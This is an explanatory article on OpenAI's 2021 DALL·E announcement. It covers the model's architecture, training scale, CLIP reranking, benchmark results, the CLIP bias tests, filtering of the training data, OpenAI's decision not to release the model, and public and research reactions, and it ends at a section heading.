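# OpenAI's DALL·E announcement of January 2021 and the unreleased model

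## What did OpenAI announce on 5 January 2021?

On 5 January 2021, OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the text generators GPT-2 and GPT-3, announced DALL·E, a neural network that makes images from written captions. Its blog post, *DALL·E* (2021), showed pictures for captions like "an armchair in the shape of an avocado", including one of a baby radish in a tutu walking a dog. The name combines those of the painter Salvador Dalí and the Pixar robot WALL-E, according to Axios' *A new AI model draws images from text*. On the same day OpenAI introduced CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Axios that the work was a step towards a single network that handles both images and text. Most of the post described what DALL·E could draw, and in one paragraph OpenAI promised to study its effects on society later.

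By then, OpenAI had released two large text models in different ways. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company chose a staged release, making the model available in planned steps with time between them to study its effects. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the versions by size: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (Parameters, or weights, are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it.) When it released the last version, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

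GPT-3 followed in June 2020, and this time OpenAI kept the weights private. Customers used the model through an API, sending text to the company's servers and receiving text back. OpenAI (2020) explained that the API brought in money, that few outsiders could afford to run such large models, and that the company could cut off anyone who misused the service. Access began with a private beta, and OpenAI ended the waiting list only once it was more confident that it could catch misuse, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022).

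### From caption to picture

DALL·E is closely related to GPT-3. Both are transformers, a type of neural network, and both predict a sequence one token at a time, where a token is one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. Much of DALL·E's design goes into turning images into such sequences, since a photograph, unlike a sentence, isn't already a sequence of symbols. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues published the details in February in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021).

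Their first step was to train a separate network, the discrete variational autoencoder or dVAE. One half of it, the encoder, takes an image of 256 by 256 pixels and returns a grid of 32 by 32 tokens. Each token is one of 8,192 possible symbols and stands, roughly, for a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The other half, the decoder, turns such a grid back into an image. The saving is easy to work out. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the original image contains 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers. The grid contains 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. Dividing the one by the other gives 192, the reduction that Ramesh and colleagues report. (This counts symbols. A colour value takes 8 bits and a token takes 13, because 8,192 is 2 to the power of 13, so in bits the image shrinks about 118-fold.)

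Feeding the pixels straight to the transformer would take far too much memory, since each image would be a sequence of nearly 200,000 items. A network trained to predict pixels also uses much of its capacity on how each one relates to its immediate neighbours, leaving less for the larger shapes that make a cat recognisable. But compression loses fine detail. When Ramesh and colleagues passed images through the dVAE and back, the texture of fur and the writing on a shopfront sometimes blurred or vanished.

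During training, a neural network learns by small adjustments, but the dVAE's encoder has to choose one symbol out of 8,192, an all-or-nothing step that provides no signal for which way to adjust. Ramesh and colleagues got round this with a known method, the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. Early in training, the encoder passes on a blend of symbols. They then gradually lowered a "temperature" setting from 1 to 1/16, which sharpened the blend towards a single choice.

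The second step was to train the transformer itself. The caption comes first, as up to 256 text tokens (whole words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 16,384). Special padding tokens fill the unused places when the caption is short. The 1,024 image tokens follow, row by row from the top left, which brings the sequence to 1,280. The transformer learns to give a probability to each token given all those before it, so that the probability of a caption and its image together is a long product:

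p(t₁, …, t₁₂₈₀) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(t₁₂₈₀ | t₁, …, t₁₂₇₉)

Training increases this product for real pairs of captions and images. Because the goal was to generate images, Ramesh and colleagues gave errors on image tokens a weight of seven-eighths and errors on text tokens a weight of one-eighth.

To make a new picture, someone supplies only the caption. The transformer produces probabilities for the first image token, and the program picks a token at random according to those probabilities. This process repeats for each following token until the grid is full. The dVAE's decoder then turns the grid into pixels. Because the choices are random, the same caption gives a different picture every time.

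The same procedure can also complete a partial image. Ramesh and colleagues gave DALL·E the tokens for the top part of an image, a photo of a cat, and a caption asking for the same cat as a sketch below. At least some of the time, DALL·E filled in the rest with a sketch of a similar cat. The researchers had not trained it for this task and had not expected the result.

### The scale of the training

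Ramesh and colleagues trained the transformer on 250 million pairs of images and text from the internet, including existing research datasets and pairs from Wikipedia. Among other things, they removed captions that were very short or not in English. The transformer has 12 billion parameters, which take up about 24 GB of memory at two bytes each. The graphics processors in OpenAI's cluster had only 16 GB each, so the team split the parameters across the eight processors in each machine. The full run used 1,024 processors and made 430,000 updates, each on 1,024 pairs, for a total of about 440 million examples, or fewer than two passes through the data.

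BBC News' *AI draws dog-walking baby radish in a tutu* wrongly reported that OpenAI had trained the system on "12 billion images and their captions". Twelve billion is the number of parameters, and the number of training images is about a fiftieth of that. The January post mentioned a dataset of text and images without giving its size, which may explain the error.

### CLIP, and the pictures that readers saw

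CLIP scores how well a caption matches an image, but does not generate images. It has two encoders, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the score. OpenAI trained the encoders to give images and their own captions higher scores than mismatched pairs. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the training task as finding which of 32,768 text snippets was actually paired with a given image. To sort photos of dogs from photos of cats, a user can score each photo against "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choose the caption with the higher score.

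OpenAI also used this score to choose images for the DALL·E post. For each caption, the team generated 512 images, ranked them by CLIP's score and showed the top 32, a method called reranking. Readers therefore saw the best sixteenth of the output, as measured by CLIP. OpenAI disclosed this and said that people had hand-picked only the thumbnails and standalone images. The selection was stricter for the February paper, where each sample was normally the single best of 512.

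The pictures are fair evidence of what DALL·E and CLIP could do together, given 512 attempts, but much weaker evidence of what a person would get from one attempt. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that reranking could have "a dramatic impact on sample quality". Ramesh and colleagues found that their automatic quality scores rose clearly as the number of candidates grew to 32, and more slowly after that.

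In a later comparison, reranking helped DALL·E's pictures match their captions but did little for their realism. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, had people choose between pictures from DALL·E and pictures from GLIDE, a newer OpenAI model. The full figures, reprinted in *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), show that GLIDE won on caption match 83% of the time against DALL·E's unranked pictures and 71% against its reranked ones. On realism, GLIDE's share went from 91% to 89%. This is roughly what one would expect, because CLIP's score measures whether a picture fits the words, and an unrealistic picture can fit them well.

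CLIP's weaknesses also affect reranking. OpenAI reported that CLIP did only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in an image, and that its results could depend on the wording of the labels. Reranking therefore probably did little to help with a caption that asked for exactly five of something.

### How DALL·E did in tests

The February paper compared DALL·E with earlier text-to-image systems. The main test used 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard research collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. Ramesh and colleagues generated one picture per caption with DALL·E and another with DF-GAN, one of the strongest earlier models. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged which picture in each pair was more realistic and which matched the caption better. The majority chose DALL·E's picture as more realistic 90.0%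 of the time and as the better match 93.3% of the time.

This lopsided result is more impressive because DF-GAN had trained on MS-COCO's captions and DALL·E had not. About 21% of the MS-COCO test photographs were in DALL·E's training data, but removing them made no significant difference to the automatic scores. Reranking is a bigger concern, because under the paper's general rule CLIP chose DALL·E's entry from 512 images. The paper describes no such selection for DF-GAN, so some of the margin may be due to CLIP.

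The automatic scores were less flattering. The main one was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. A program runs both sets through Inception, an image classifier, and keeps the internal features that the classifier computes for each image. It then summarises each set by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those features, as if they followed a bell curve in many dimensions, and measures how far apart the two curves lie:

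FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero. DALL·E came within 2 points of the best earlier model on MS-COCO but was nearly 40 points behind on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a general model does badly on such specialised material without further training on it, but they did not investigate further.

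*FLD+* (2024) notes that FID often disagrees with human ratings of text-to-image models, and *TRIG* (2026) summarises work reporting that even the way images are resized can change the score. A gap of 2 points is therefore too small to support a conclusion, but 40 points is large enough to take seriously. The larger gap also fits the fact that telling bird species apart depends on fine markings.

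The dVAE discards fine detail. When Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred both the real MS-COCO photographs and every model's output, DALL·E moved from just behind the best score to about 6 points ahead of the other models. Similarly, when researchers blurred GLIDE's pictures, its win rate on realism against reranked DALL·E fell from 89% to 72%. DALL·E seems to have been better at laying out a scene than at rendering its fine detail.

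### The failures OpenAI described

In the post, OpenAI acknowledged some of DALL·E's weaknesses. It gave the example of a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants, which a model can draw correctly only by matching each colour to the right garment. OpenAI wrote that DALL·E tended to mix up colours and objects as the number of objects grew, with the success rate falling "sharply". Ramesh and colleagues saw the same fault with a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, where sometimes both animals wore sweaters.

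Success with these crowded scenes also depended on wording. One caption might work while another with the same meaning often gave no correct picture. Repeating the caption in slightly different words sometimes helped, which suggests that the model did not reliably understand what the sentence meant.

OpenAI's *DALL·E* describes further failures in the notes between its pictures. When asked to combine a snail and a faucet into one object, DALL·E sometimes drew them separately. Long text in images failed more often than short text, and "navy" clothes could come out light blue or nearly black. The team also tried DALL·E on Raven's progressive matrices, a visual intelligence test that involves completing patterns. It often completed the simple patterns correctly but got almost none of the hardest set right. Inverting the colours, which should make no difference to a person, generally made its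 results worse.

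## What did OpenAI say about DALL·E's risks?

In the January post, OpenAI discussed DALL·E's effects on society in one paragraph of two sentences. It recognised that work on generative models could have "significant, broad societal impacts". It said it planned to analyse the "economic impact on certain work processes and professions", the potential for bias in the model's outputs, and "the longer term ethical challenges implied by this technology".

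VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted both sentences on the day of the announcement, with only punctuation differences. OpenAI had not changed the wording by 24 November 2021, more than ten months later, when the Internet Archive saved a copy of the page. The page still described the studies as future work.

### Three subjects, none of them misuse

OpenAI did not say which professions it had in mind, but judging by the rest of the post, they probably included designers and illustrators. The team tried DALL·E on fashion and interior design, had it draw animals and emoji as illustrations, and suggested product design as another use. OpenAI also did not say what it meant to find out about these professions, for instance whether it would look at wages, the number of commissions or how designers work.

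The other two subjects are even vaguer. OpenAI wrote of "the potential for bias", which leaves open whether there was any, and almost anything could count as a longer-term ethical challenge. It gave no method or date, named no team to do the work, and did not promise to publish the findings. It also wrote of "models like DALL·E", so it could keep the promise by studying a later model instead. Because the plan was so loose, OpenAI could satisfy it easily, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it had.

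OpenAI did not name any misuse, such as fake photographs made to deceive people, pictures made to harass someone, or sexual images. The paragraph is easy to misremember as a warning about such things because OpenAI had given that kind of warning about GPT-2 two years earlier. A generous reader could count misuse among the longer-term ethical challenges, but this is a stretch, because someone can harass a person with a fake picture as soon as they have access to a good enough image generator.

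Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI called DALL·E's knowledge of places and landmarks "surprisingly precise in some ways and flawed in others". This remark is about accuracy, which is hard to separate from bias here because a model with little information about a country will base its images of that country on whatever pictures are most common online.

### The bias tests on CLIP

OpenAI did much more to examine the risks of CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021), the CLIP paper, came out on the same day as the DALL·E post. Its section on broader impacts reports several experiments on how the model treats pictures of people.

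The main test used FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by age, gender and race. Its labels divide people into two genders and seven races, and OpenAI acknowledged that such categories are themselves a problem. CLIP gives each photograph the label that scores highest. Radford and colleagues took 10,000 of the photographs and added seven labels to FairFace's own. Four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). None of the seven is a correct label for a photograph of a face, so CLIP made an error whenever it assigned one.

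About 4.9% of all the photographs ended up with a non-human label. Men received a crime-related label 16.5% of the time and women 9.8%. The differences by race were larger:

| FairFace race category | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
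| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP's rates of crime-related and non-human labels add up to 30.8% for Black faces and 30.4% for White faces, so a single overall error rate would have hidden the difference in the kinds of error. CLIP gave crime-related labels to White faces more often than to any other group's, and it gave non-human labels to Black faces nearly twice as often as to the next group's. Three of the four non-human labels were apes, and comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult.

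Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed any of this. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, a short document stating what the model is for, what it was trained on and where it fails, reports how well CLIP told men from women. CLIP was right more than 96% of the time for every race, and did slightly worse on White faces than on any others.

Age made a big difference too, and here Radford and colleagues tried a change. Because people under 20 received the offensive labels most often, the researchers added one more label, "child", and ran the test again. The figures below combine the crime-related and non-human labels:

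| Age | Without "child" | With "child" |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |

OpenAI reported in the CLIP post that the rate for everyone under 20 fell from about 32.3% to about 8.7%. The researchers had added a label to the list without retraining or altering CLIP. Whoever writes the list therefore has a good deal of control over how much harm the model does, which is a problem when the model's selling point is that anyone can write their own list. But the new label barely helped adults. CLIP still classified between 13% and 19% of them as criminals or animals, so the missing label explains the results for children much better than the results for adults.

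In another experiment, Radford and colleagues gave CLIP official portraits of members of the US Congress. When they included labels that CLIP considered very unlikely, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. With a different set of labels, CLIP attached words about hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men.

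OpenAI also considered CLIP's potential use in surveillance. CLIP correctly named the celebrity in a photograph 59.2% of the time when choosing from 100 candidates, and 43.3% of the time when choosing from 1,000. OpenAI noted that commercial systems did considerably better. But it worried that CLIP would make small, unusual surveillance projects easier to set up, because it needs no special training data for a new task. In the model card, OpenAI ruled out surveillance and facial recognition however well CLIP performed, and ruled out all other deployed uses for the time being.

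Radford and colleagues called this analysis preliminary and said it was meant to "give a glimpse" of the model's biases. It still included measurements, and OpenAI published nothing comparable for DALL·E.

The CLIP results bear only indirectly on DALL·E, which is a separate model, and labelling a face is a different task from drawing one. The two models shared some training material, since both learned from captioned images on the internet, including parts of a photo collection called YFCC100M. OpenAI also used CLIP to select which of DALL·E's pictures readers saw. If CLIP associates doctors with men, its top-ranked pictures for "a photo of a doctor" may show more men than women, even when DALL·E drew equal numbers of each. OpenAI did not report whether this happened.

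OpenAI also had people who could have checked. Pamela Mishkin, Gretchen Krueger and Sandhini Agarwal co-wrote the CLIP paper, and the DALL·E post credits all three as supporting authors.

### The paper and the model card of February 2021

None of those three co-wrote the DALL·E paper, which followed in February and has eight authors. The paper has no section on societal impact, though it isn't short. One appendix gives a thirteen-step account of how the team compressed the data passing between its machines, and another reproduces the form that the Mechanical Turk workers filled in. The form had no question about whether a picture was offensive or relied on a stereotype.

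OpenAI's *Model Card* for DALL·E, published that month, covers only the dVAE, which compresses images into tokens. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying repository that the transformer, which generates images from captions, "is not part of this code release". The card's section on limitations is about lost detail. OpenAI advised against using the dVAE as a general image compressor and wrote nothing in the card about bias or misuse.

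For the dVAE alone, this is defensible. Ramesh and colleagues trained it on images without captions, so it cannot connect a face with a word like "criminal" or draw anything on request. One could still ask whether it blurs some faces more than others, but that question is narrower than the ones Radford and colleagues asked about CLIP. But a reader looking for DALL·E's model card would find this one and might mistake it for an account of the whole system.

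### What OpenAI removed from the training data

A model learns to draw what is in its training data, so one way to judge the risk of sexual or violent pictures is to check what the developer removed from that data. Ramesh and colleagues wrote that they had used a subset of the filters that Sharma and colleagues at Google designed in 2018 for a dataset called Conceptual Captions. In the four examples they gave, they dropped very short captions, non-English captions, captions that were mostly boilerplate (such as "photographed on" followed by a date), and images more than twice as long in one direction as in the other. Cropping such an image to a square might cut off what the caption described. All four filters were meant to keep the captions useful, and none removed images because of what they showed.

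Google's original list was longer. According to Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, the first step screened images by size, shape and a score for adult content, and removed more than 65% of the candidates. The next step removed captions that had adult content, used strongly emotional language or described nothing, and kept only 3% of the pairs that reached it. Google then used image classifiers to check that at least one word of the caption matched something in the picture. It also replaced names with general terms, so a caption naming the actress Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet became "actor on the red carpet".

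Ramesh and colleagues did not say whether OpenAI used the adult-content filters. They introduced their examples with the word "include", so there may have been others. Google had already screened Conceptual Captions, which was part of DALL·E's training data, but it made up only about 3.3 million of the 250 million pairs, or 1.3%. For most of the rest, readers have only the four examples, and they could not inspect the images because OpenAI stated in the dVAE's model card that it would not release the dataset. Ramesh and colleagues also did not mention replacing names with general words such as "actor". This matters for fake pictures of real people, because a model that has only seen "actor" cannot learn what a particular actor looks like from her name.

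OpenAI was a little more open about CLIP's data, though not entirely consistent. Radford and colleagues called it "unfiltered and uncurated", but OpenAI wrote in CLIP's model card that it had crawled only websites with policies against excessively violent and adult images. It later went further for DALL·E's successor, and its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* covers filters for violent and sexual images.

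### Was this enough for a research preview?

OpenAI said little about DALL·E's risks, offering only two sentences and a plan, although it had withheld GPT-2 over fears of misuse and measured CLIP's biases in some detail. VentureBeat was more specific on the day of the announcement. It pointed out that GPT-3 had shown marked anti-Muslim bias and more negative sentiment about Black people, and that DALL·E, as a version of GPT-3, might have the same faults.

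Listing DALL·E's possible misuses was arguably less urgent than it would have been for a product, because nobody outside OpenAI could use the model to harass anyone. The post was a research preview, and visitors to the website got what VentureBeat called a "controlled demo", in which they could not type whatever they liked. Differences in access would also explain why OpenAI documented some models so much better than others. It intended CLIP for other researchers to use, and gave it bias tests and a strict model card. It released the dVAE with a short card, but wrote no card for the transformer, which it did not release.

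The reply is convincing about misuse but weak on bias. OpenAI could have checked whether DALL·E drew nurses as women and executives as men without giving anyone else access. It had the model, the processors and a method for generating 512 pictures per caption, and one person could have counted the results in an afternoon. The study would not have been thorough, but OpenAI's study of CLIP wasn't either, and OpenAI was right to publish it. Listing the content filters would have taken even less work.

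Keeping the transformer private also did not prevent other people from building their own image generators. Ramesh and colleagues had explained their method in enough detail to help anyone who wanted to try, and OpenAI said the dVAE was intended to help others with "training their own generative models".

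## Did OpenAI decide not to release DALL·E, and how did people react?

OpenAI is not known to have publicly announced any decision against releasing DALL·E. Its January post doesn't mention release. CNN Business reported that week that the company had "not yet determined how or when it will release the model", according to local station KTVZ's copy of the story, *A radish in a tutu walking a dog?* WIRED reported later in January that OpenAI had not decided whether to release the full version of either DALL·E or CLIP.

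CNN's "how or when" suggests an eventual release, while WIRED's "whether" does not. But both are reporters' paraphrases, and the difference is too small to show that OpenAI grew more reluctant during the month.

The nearest it came to a refusal was in February, when it published the dVAE and noted that the transformer was not part of "this code release". The phrase leaves room for another release, but none followed. OpenAI's repository has only three commits, or recorded sets of changes, in its whole history. The company later described the two models differently in a timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022): it "announces the first DALL·E and open-sources CLIP". (The timeline puts both in December 2020, a month too early.)

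Some people understandably thought OpenAI had released DALL·E. CNN's story opens by reporting a release and only explains several paragraphs later that the model was unreleased. Engadget's *OpenAI's DALL-E app generates images from just a description* called it an "AI app" and sent readers to OpenAI's blog to play with it, and BBC News wrote that OpenAI was inviting users to create their own images.

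The name also causes confusion, because OpenAI reused it for DALL·E 2. Michigan Public (2022) was referring to that later model when it reported that only vetted testers had used "DALL-E", which OpenAI had unveiled "earlier this year". OpenAI's reasons for limiting access to DALL·E 2 in 2022 may not apply to the 2021 model.

### What outsiders could use

Visitors to OpenAI's website could change a caption by choosing words from drop-down lists, but they could not type their own. They could, for example, turn the avocado armchair into a clock in the form of a Rubik's cube. *What type of giraffe would you like today?*, a post on the machine learning blog AI Weirdness, describes the captions as pre-generated. There were hundreds of them, and OpenAI had already made the pictures.

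Reporters got slightly more access. OpenAI ran four captions for CNN Business, whose staff could not use the model themselves. The pandas eating cotton candy came out well, and the Empire State Building at sunset more or less did too. But only one of the boats had a clear "happy birthday" written on it, and many of the flamingos playing tennis with a cat looked strange. Four captions are a tiny sample, and CNN did not report how many attempts OpenAI made at each. Still, these were among the few captions that OpenAI had not chosen itself, and DALL·E had trouble with long text and with several objects at once, as the company had already described.

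OpenAI was more open with CLIP and the dVAE, which anyone could download. Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on the release of GPT-2, later proposed a scale for comparing such choices. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access:

- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system, though the developer may have announced that it exists.
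- **Staged:** the developer opens the system up gradually.
- **Hosted:** people use it on the developer's servers through a simple interface, such as a web page.
- **API:** people's own programs can send it requests, which gives researchers more to work with.
- **Downloadable:** people can run the model themselves, but the developer holds back other parts, such as the training data.
- **Fully open:** everything is available, including the training data.

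Solaiman rates each system by how its developer first released it. By that standard DALL·E was fully closed, because on the day of the announcement nobody outside OpenAI could run any part of it. The web page looks a little like hosted access, but that would mean giving the model an input and seeing what came out, and visitors could only call up pictures that already existed. Rating each part separately shows more of what OpenAI did:

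| Part | What outsiders got | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E's transformer | Ready-made pictures for preset captions; a few captions run for reporters | Fully closed |
| DALL·E's dVAE | Code and weights, from February 2021 | Downloadable |
| CLIP | Small versions in January 2021, larger ones up to April 2022 | Staged, and downloadable at each step |
| OpenAI's training datasets | Nothing, though some of the material was already public | Fully closed |

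Solaiman also considers what a developer publishes about a model, such as a technical paper, the training code or test results. OpenAI explained fairly openly how DALL·E worked. *Tell Me a Picture*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, noted in January that the DALL·E paper was still to come, and the paper appeared in February. In March, Aditya Ramesh, who led the work, was the guest on a 118-minute podcast about it, *Episode #3* (2021). But OpenAI did not publish the transformer's training code or any tests of its biases.

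### Was it a staged release?

The term fits CLIP reasonably well, and OpenAI used it in CLIP's model card. OpenAI released small versions in January 2021 and larger ones in steps over the next year. In April 2022, it released the version used for most of the results in the CLIP paper.

Solaiman's definition also requires the developer to set the period in advance and to use the time between steps to reduce risks, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-2. CLIP's model card lists the steps but gives no timetable or account of what OpenAI learned between them. CLIP came out in stages, but it is less clear that the stages helped reduce risks.

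DALL·E does not fit the definition, since OpenAI never announced any steps. Publishing the dVAE could be considered a first step, but the dVAE only compresses and restores images, so nobody could learn from it what people would ask DALL·E to draw. By contrast, the small versions of GPT-2 write worse text than the full model but do the same job, so people can learn something from them about how others might use or misuse the larger one.

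### Why OpenAI may have kept it private

OpenAI is not known to have explained why it didn't release the transformer, so the reason has to be inferred from what the company did and what its staff later recalled.

After GPT-2, the obvious guess is that OpenAI held DALL·E back for fear of misuse. AI Weirdness thought there was "a good reason" why the preset captions were all about animals, food and household items: DALL·E could probably draw very violent pictures, or illustrate racist descriptions. The demo was slightly less tame than that, since it also showed landmarks and the head of a well-known figure, but visitors couldn't ask for a bloody scene or a picture of an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI did take precautions with DALL·E 2. Fortune (2022) reported that the company had tried to remove some kinds of images from the training data, and that it used filters and human reviewers to check the model's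 output.

However, OpenAI had openly given this reason for withholding GPT-2, but not for withholding DALL·E. Publishing the method was also odd if OpenAI was mainly worried about people having such a model.

OpenAI may also have used preset captions to save on computing costs. With the same reranking, a live demo would have had to generate 512 pictures of 1,024 tokens each, or 524,288 predictions, every time somebody typed a caption.

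Money is another possible motive. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, and Sutskever told WIRED that commercial uses of the new work were possible, although the focus was on research. Fortune observed that OpenAI's language research had often turned into products within about 18 months. In July 2022, 18 months after the January post, Michigan Public reported that OpenAI was about to let many more people use a different model, DALL·E 2. OpenAI charged for this version, according to the company's timeline.

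Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was thinking about releases in terms of competition at least by the following year. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an email that Altman sent to the board on 1 October 2022, which came to light in the Musk v. Altman lawsuit. Altman wanted to beat Stability AI or another rival to releasing a language model that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to find funding.

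The email is weak evidence about DALL·E because it concerns a language model, was written 21 months later, and shows Altman arguing for releasing something rather than withholding it. OpenAI also never sold DALL·E, which counts against the idea that it was protecting a product. It could have offered the model through an API, as it had with GPT-3 only months before.

DALL·E may not have been good enough to sell. OpenAI presented it as research from the start, and Dynamically Typed's *DALL·E and CLIP* quotes a note in which Sutskever called the two models "research announcements". Ramesh told VentureBeat (2023) that he had mainly wanted to push the research as far as possible. He wanted to find out whether a model trained on enough images and text could depict situations absent from its training data, much as people can imagine things they have never seen. He expected DALL·E 2 to be only an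 update and was surprised that people were starting to find it useful.

Altman's recollection is similar. In MIT Technology Review's *Generative AI is changing everything*, he said that OpenAI's staff almost always build something first and then use it for a while to work out what it is for. With DALL·E 2, he said, they knew immediately that "this was the product". That implies they had not felt the same about DALL·E. Both men were speaking after DALL·E 2 had succeeded, which may have made its predecessor look more like an experiment than it had seemed at the time.

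Unfinished research is a good explanation for why OpenAI didn't release a product, but not for why it didn't share the weights with other researchers. Researchers often work with unfinished models, and OpenAI had just given them one, CLIP.

DALL·E probably went unreleased because it wasn't ready to be a product and then became out of date. OpenAI had been in the habit of keeping its largest models private since GPT-3, so it needed no special reason to do so again. By late 2021 it had built GLIDE, which beat DALL·E in OpenAI's own comparisons, and a small team was already trying out the next version of DALL·E. Releasing the old one would have cost OpenAI little in lost sales by then. OpenAI still didn't release it, which counts somewhat against the commercial explanation and is consistent with the company having moved on. But misuse could also have been a reason, and nothing on record rules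 it out.

### Delight, and doubts about originality

Most early reactions were enthusiastic. François Chollet, an engineer at Google, called the work "really cool", according to BBC News. *Tell Me a Picture* praised DALL·E for handling "a startling variety of prompts with flair", although some clocks that were meant to be pentagonal had six or seven sides. AI Weirdness enjoyed the failures as much as the successes. When given a picture of a red teapot and asked to draw a broken version underneath, DALL·E sometimes drew a teapot in pieces and sometimes one with extra handles and spouts. AI Weirdness suspected "some confusion between 'broken' and 'cursed'".

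OpenAI's publicity helped draw attention to DALL·E. The AI researcher Matt White told VentureBeat that DALL·E was not the first work on making images from text, but that OpenAI had promoted it to the general public as well as to researchers. Most of the public had probably never seen the blurry images earlier systems produced.

Mark Riedl, an associate professor at Georgia Tech, was impressed but suspicious. He pointed out on Twitter that searching Google for descriptions such as "burrito animals" and "cartoon daikon" turned up similar pictures, so perhaps DALL·E had copied some of its work. He also noted that it had failed to blend a snail with a harmonica, but admitted that he wasn't sure how to do it either. He later told the BBC that using concepts in new ways was an important part of creativity.

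AI Weirdness also relied on a web search but reached the opposite conclusion about copying. It found nothing like "capybara in a wizard hat playing a grand piano" online from before OpenAI's post, and inferred that DALL·E must have made something new. Neither search settles the matter, because DALL·E may not have copied any of the cartoon radishes found online, and may have copied the capybara, the hat or the piano even if no earlier image combined them. The proper test would be to search the training images for close matches, but outsiders did not have those images. The Next Web (2021) advised readers to ask whether the results came from memorised material, but acknowledged that it didn't yet know what the dataset was.

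Riedl tested this from the outside by using the drop-down lists to ask for a shrimp in pyjamas flying a kite, which he expected to be rare in the training data. The pictures were blurrier than those of the radish in the tutu. According to KTVZ, he concluded that DALL·E does better with familiar concepts, and that there must be a surprising number of cartoon vegetables on the internet. One caption is weak evidence, but the result fits a model that combines concepts common in its training data and does poorly with rarer ones, which is more than copying but less than the free imagination implied in some headlines.

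### Complaints about access

Some people were already considering what would happen if anyone could use DALL·E. Engadget saw "vast potential to disrupt fields like stock photography and illustration". In one online discussion, a commenter predicted that the technology would kill the stock image business. Another found the possibilities for abuse scary and thought a search engine offering such a tool would have to block some requests.

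AI Weirdness also came closest to defending the withholding of the model. It expected DALL·E to show racial and gender bias when asked for a "doctor" or a "manager", and guessed that OpenAI might release it only to certain users under strict terms of service. OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2 in much this way a year later. But AI Weirdness did not welcome the restrictions, and "would dearly love to try some experiments".

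Other people objected to the secrecy. Andrei Barbu, a researcher at MIT, complained that scientists could neither build on the work nor reproduce it. This was true of DALL·E in January, when OpenAI had released no paper, code or model. The February releases partly addressed his complaint by giving researchers the dVAE to build on and a detailed description of how OpenAI had trained the transformer. But to reproduce the whole system, they would still have had to collect about 250 million captioned images and find the computing power to train on them, which few university groups could afford.

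Travis Hoppe, a data scientist, expected that OpenAI would never release DALL·E's code. OpenAI did release the code for the dVAE, but not for the transformer, which was the part people wanted.

Barbu's complaint matters for safety as well as science. Solaiman points out that only the developer can study a fully closed system, and that outsiders can learn little about its biases from hand-picked samples. Anyone who wanted to see what DALL·E drew for "doctor" or "manager" had to wait for OpenAI to run the test.

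## What happened to the promised studies, and did withholding the model matter?

In the same month that OpenAI announced DALL·E, the programmer Phil Wang began publishing DALLE-pytorch, free code for training a model of the same kind. Volunteers then used it to train small models. At least four other groups built something similar before the end of 2021:

| Project | First public | Parameters | Relation to OpenAI's work |
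|---|---|---|---|
| DALLE-pytorch (Phil Wang and volunteers) | January 2021 | Chosen by the user | Follows the published method, with OpenAI's dVAE as an option |
| CogView (led by Tsinghua University, China) | May 2021 | 4 billion | Similar method, but its own image tokens and its own way of ranking pictures |
| DALL·E mini (volunteers) | July 2021 | 0.4 billion | Follows the published method and uses CLIP for reranking |
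| ruDALL-E (Sber, a Russian bank) | November 2021 | 1.3 billion | Follows the published method, with a Russian version of CLIP |
| minDALL-E (Kakao Brain, South Korea) | December 2021 | 1.3 billion | Follows the published method and uses CLIP for reranking |

OpenAI's paper and CLIP helped these groups more than the dVAE did. Most turned images into tokens with a VQGAN, a type of network that researchers at Heidelberg University had described in December 2020, before OpenAI's announcement.

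### A copy for under $200

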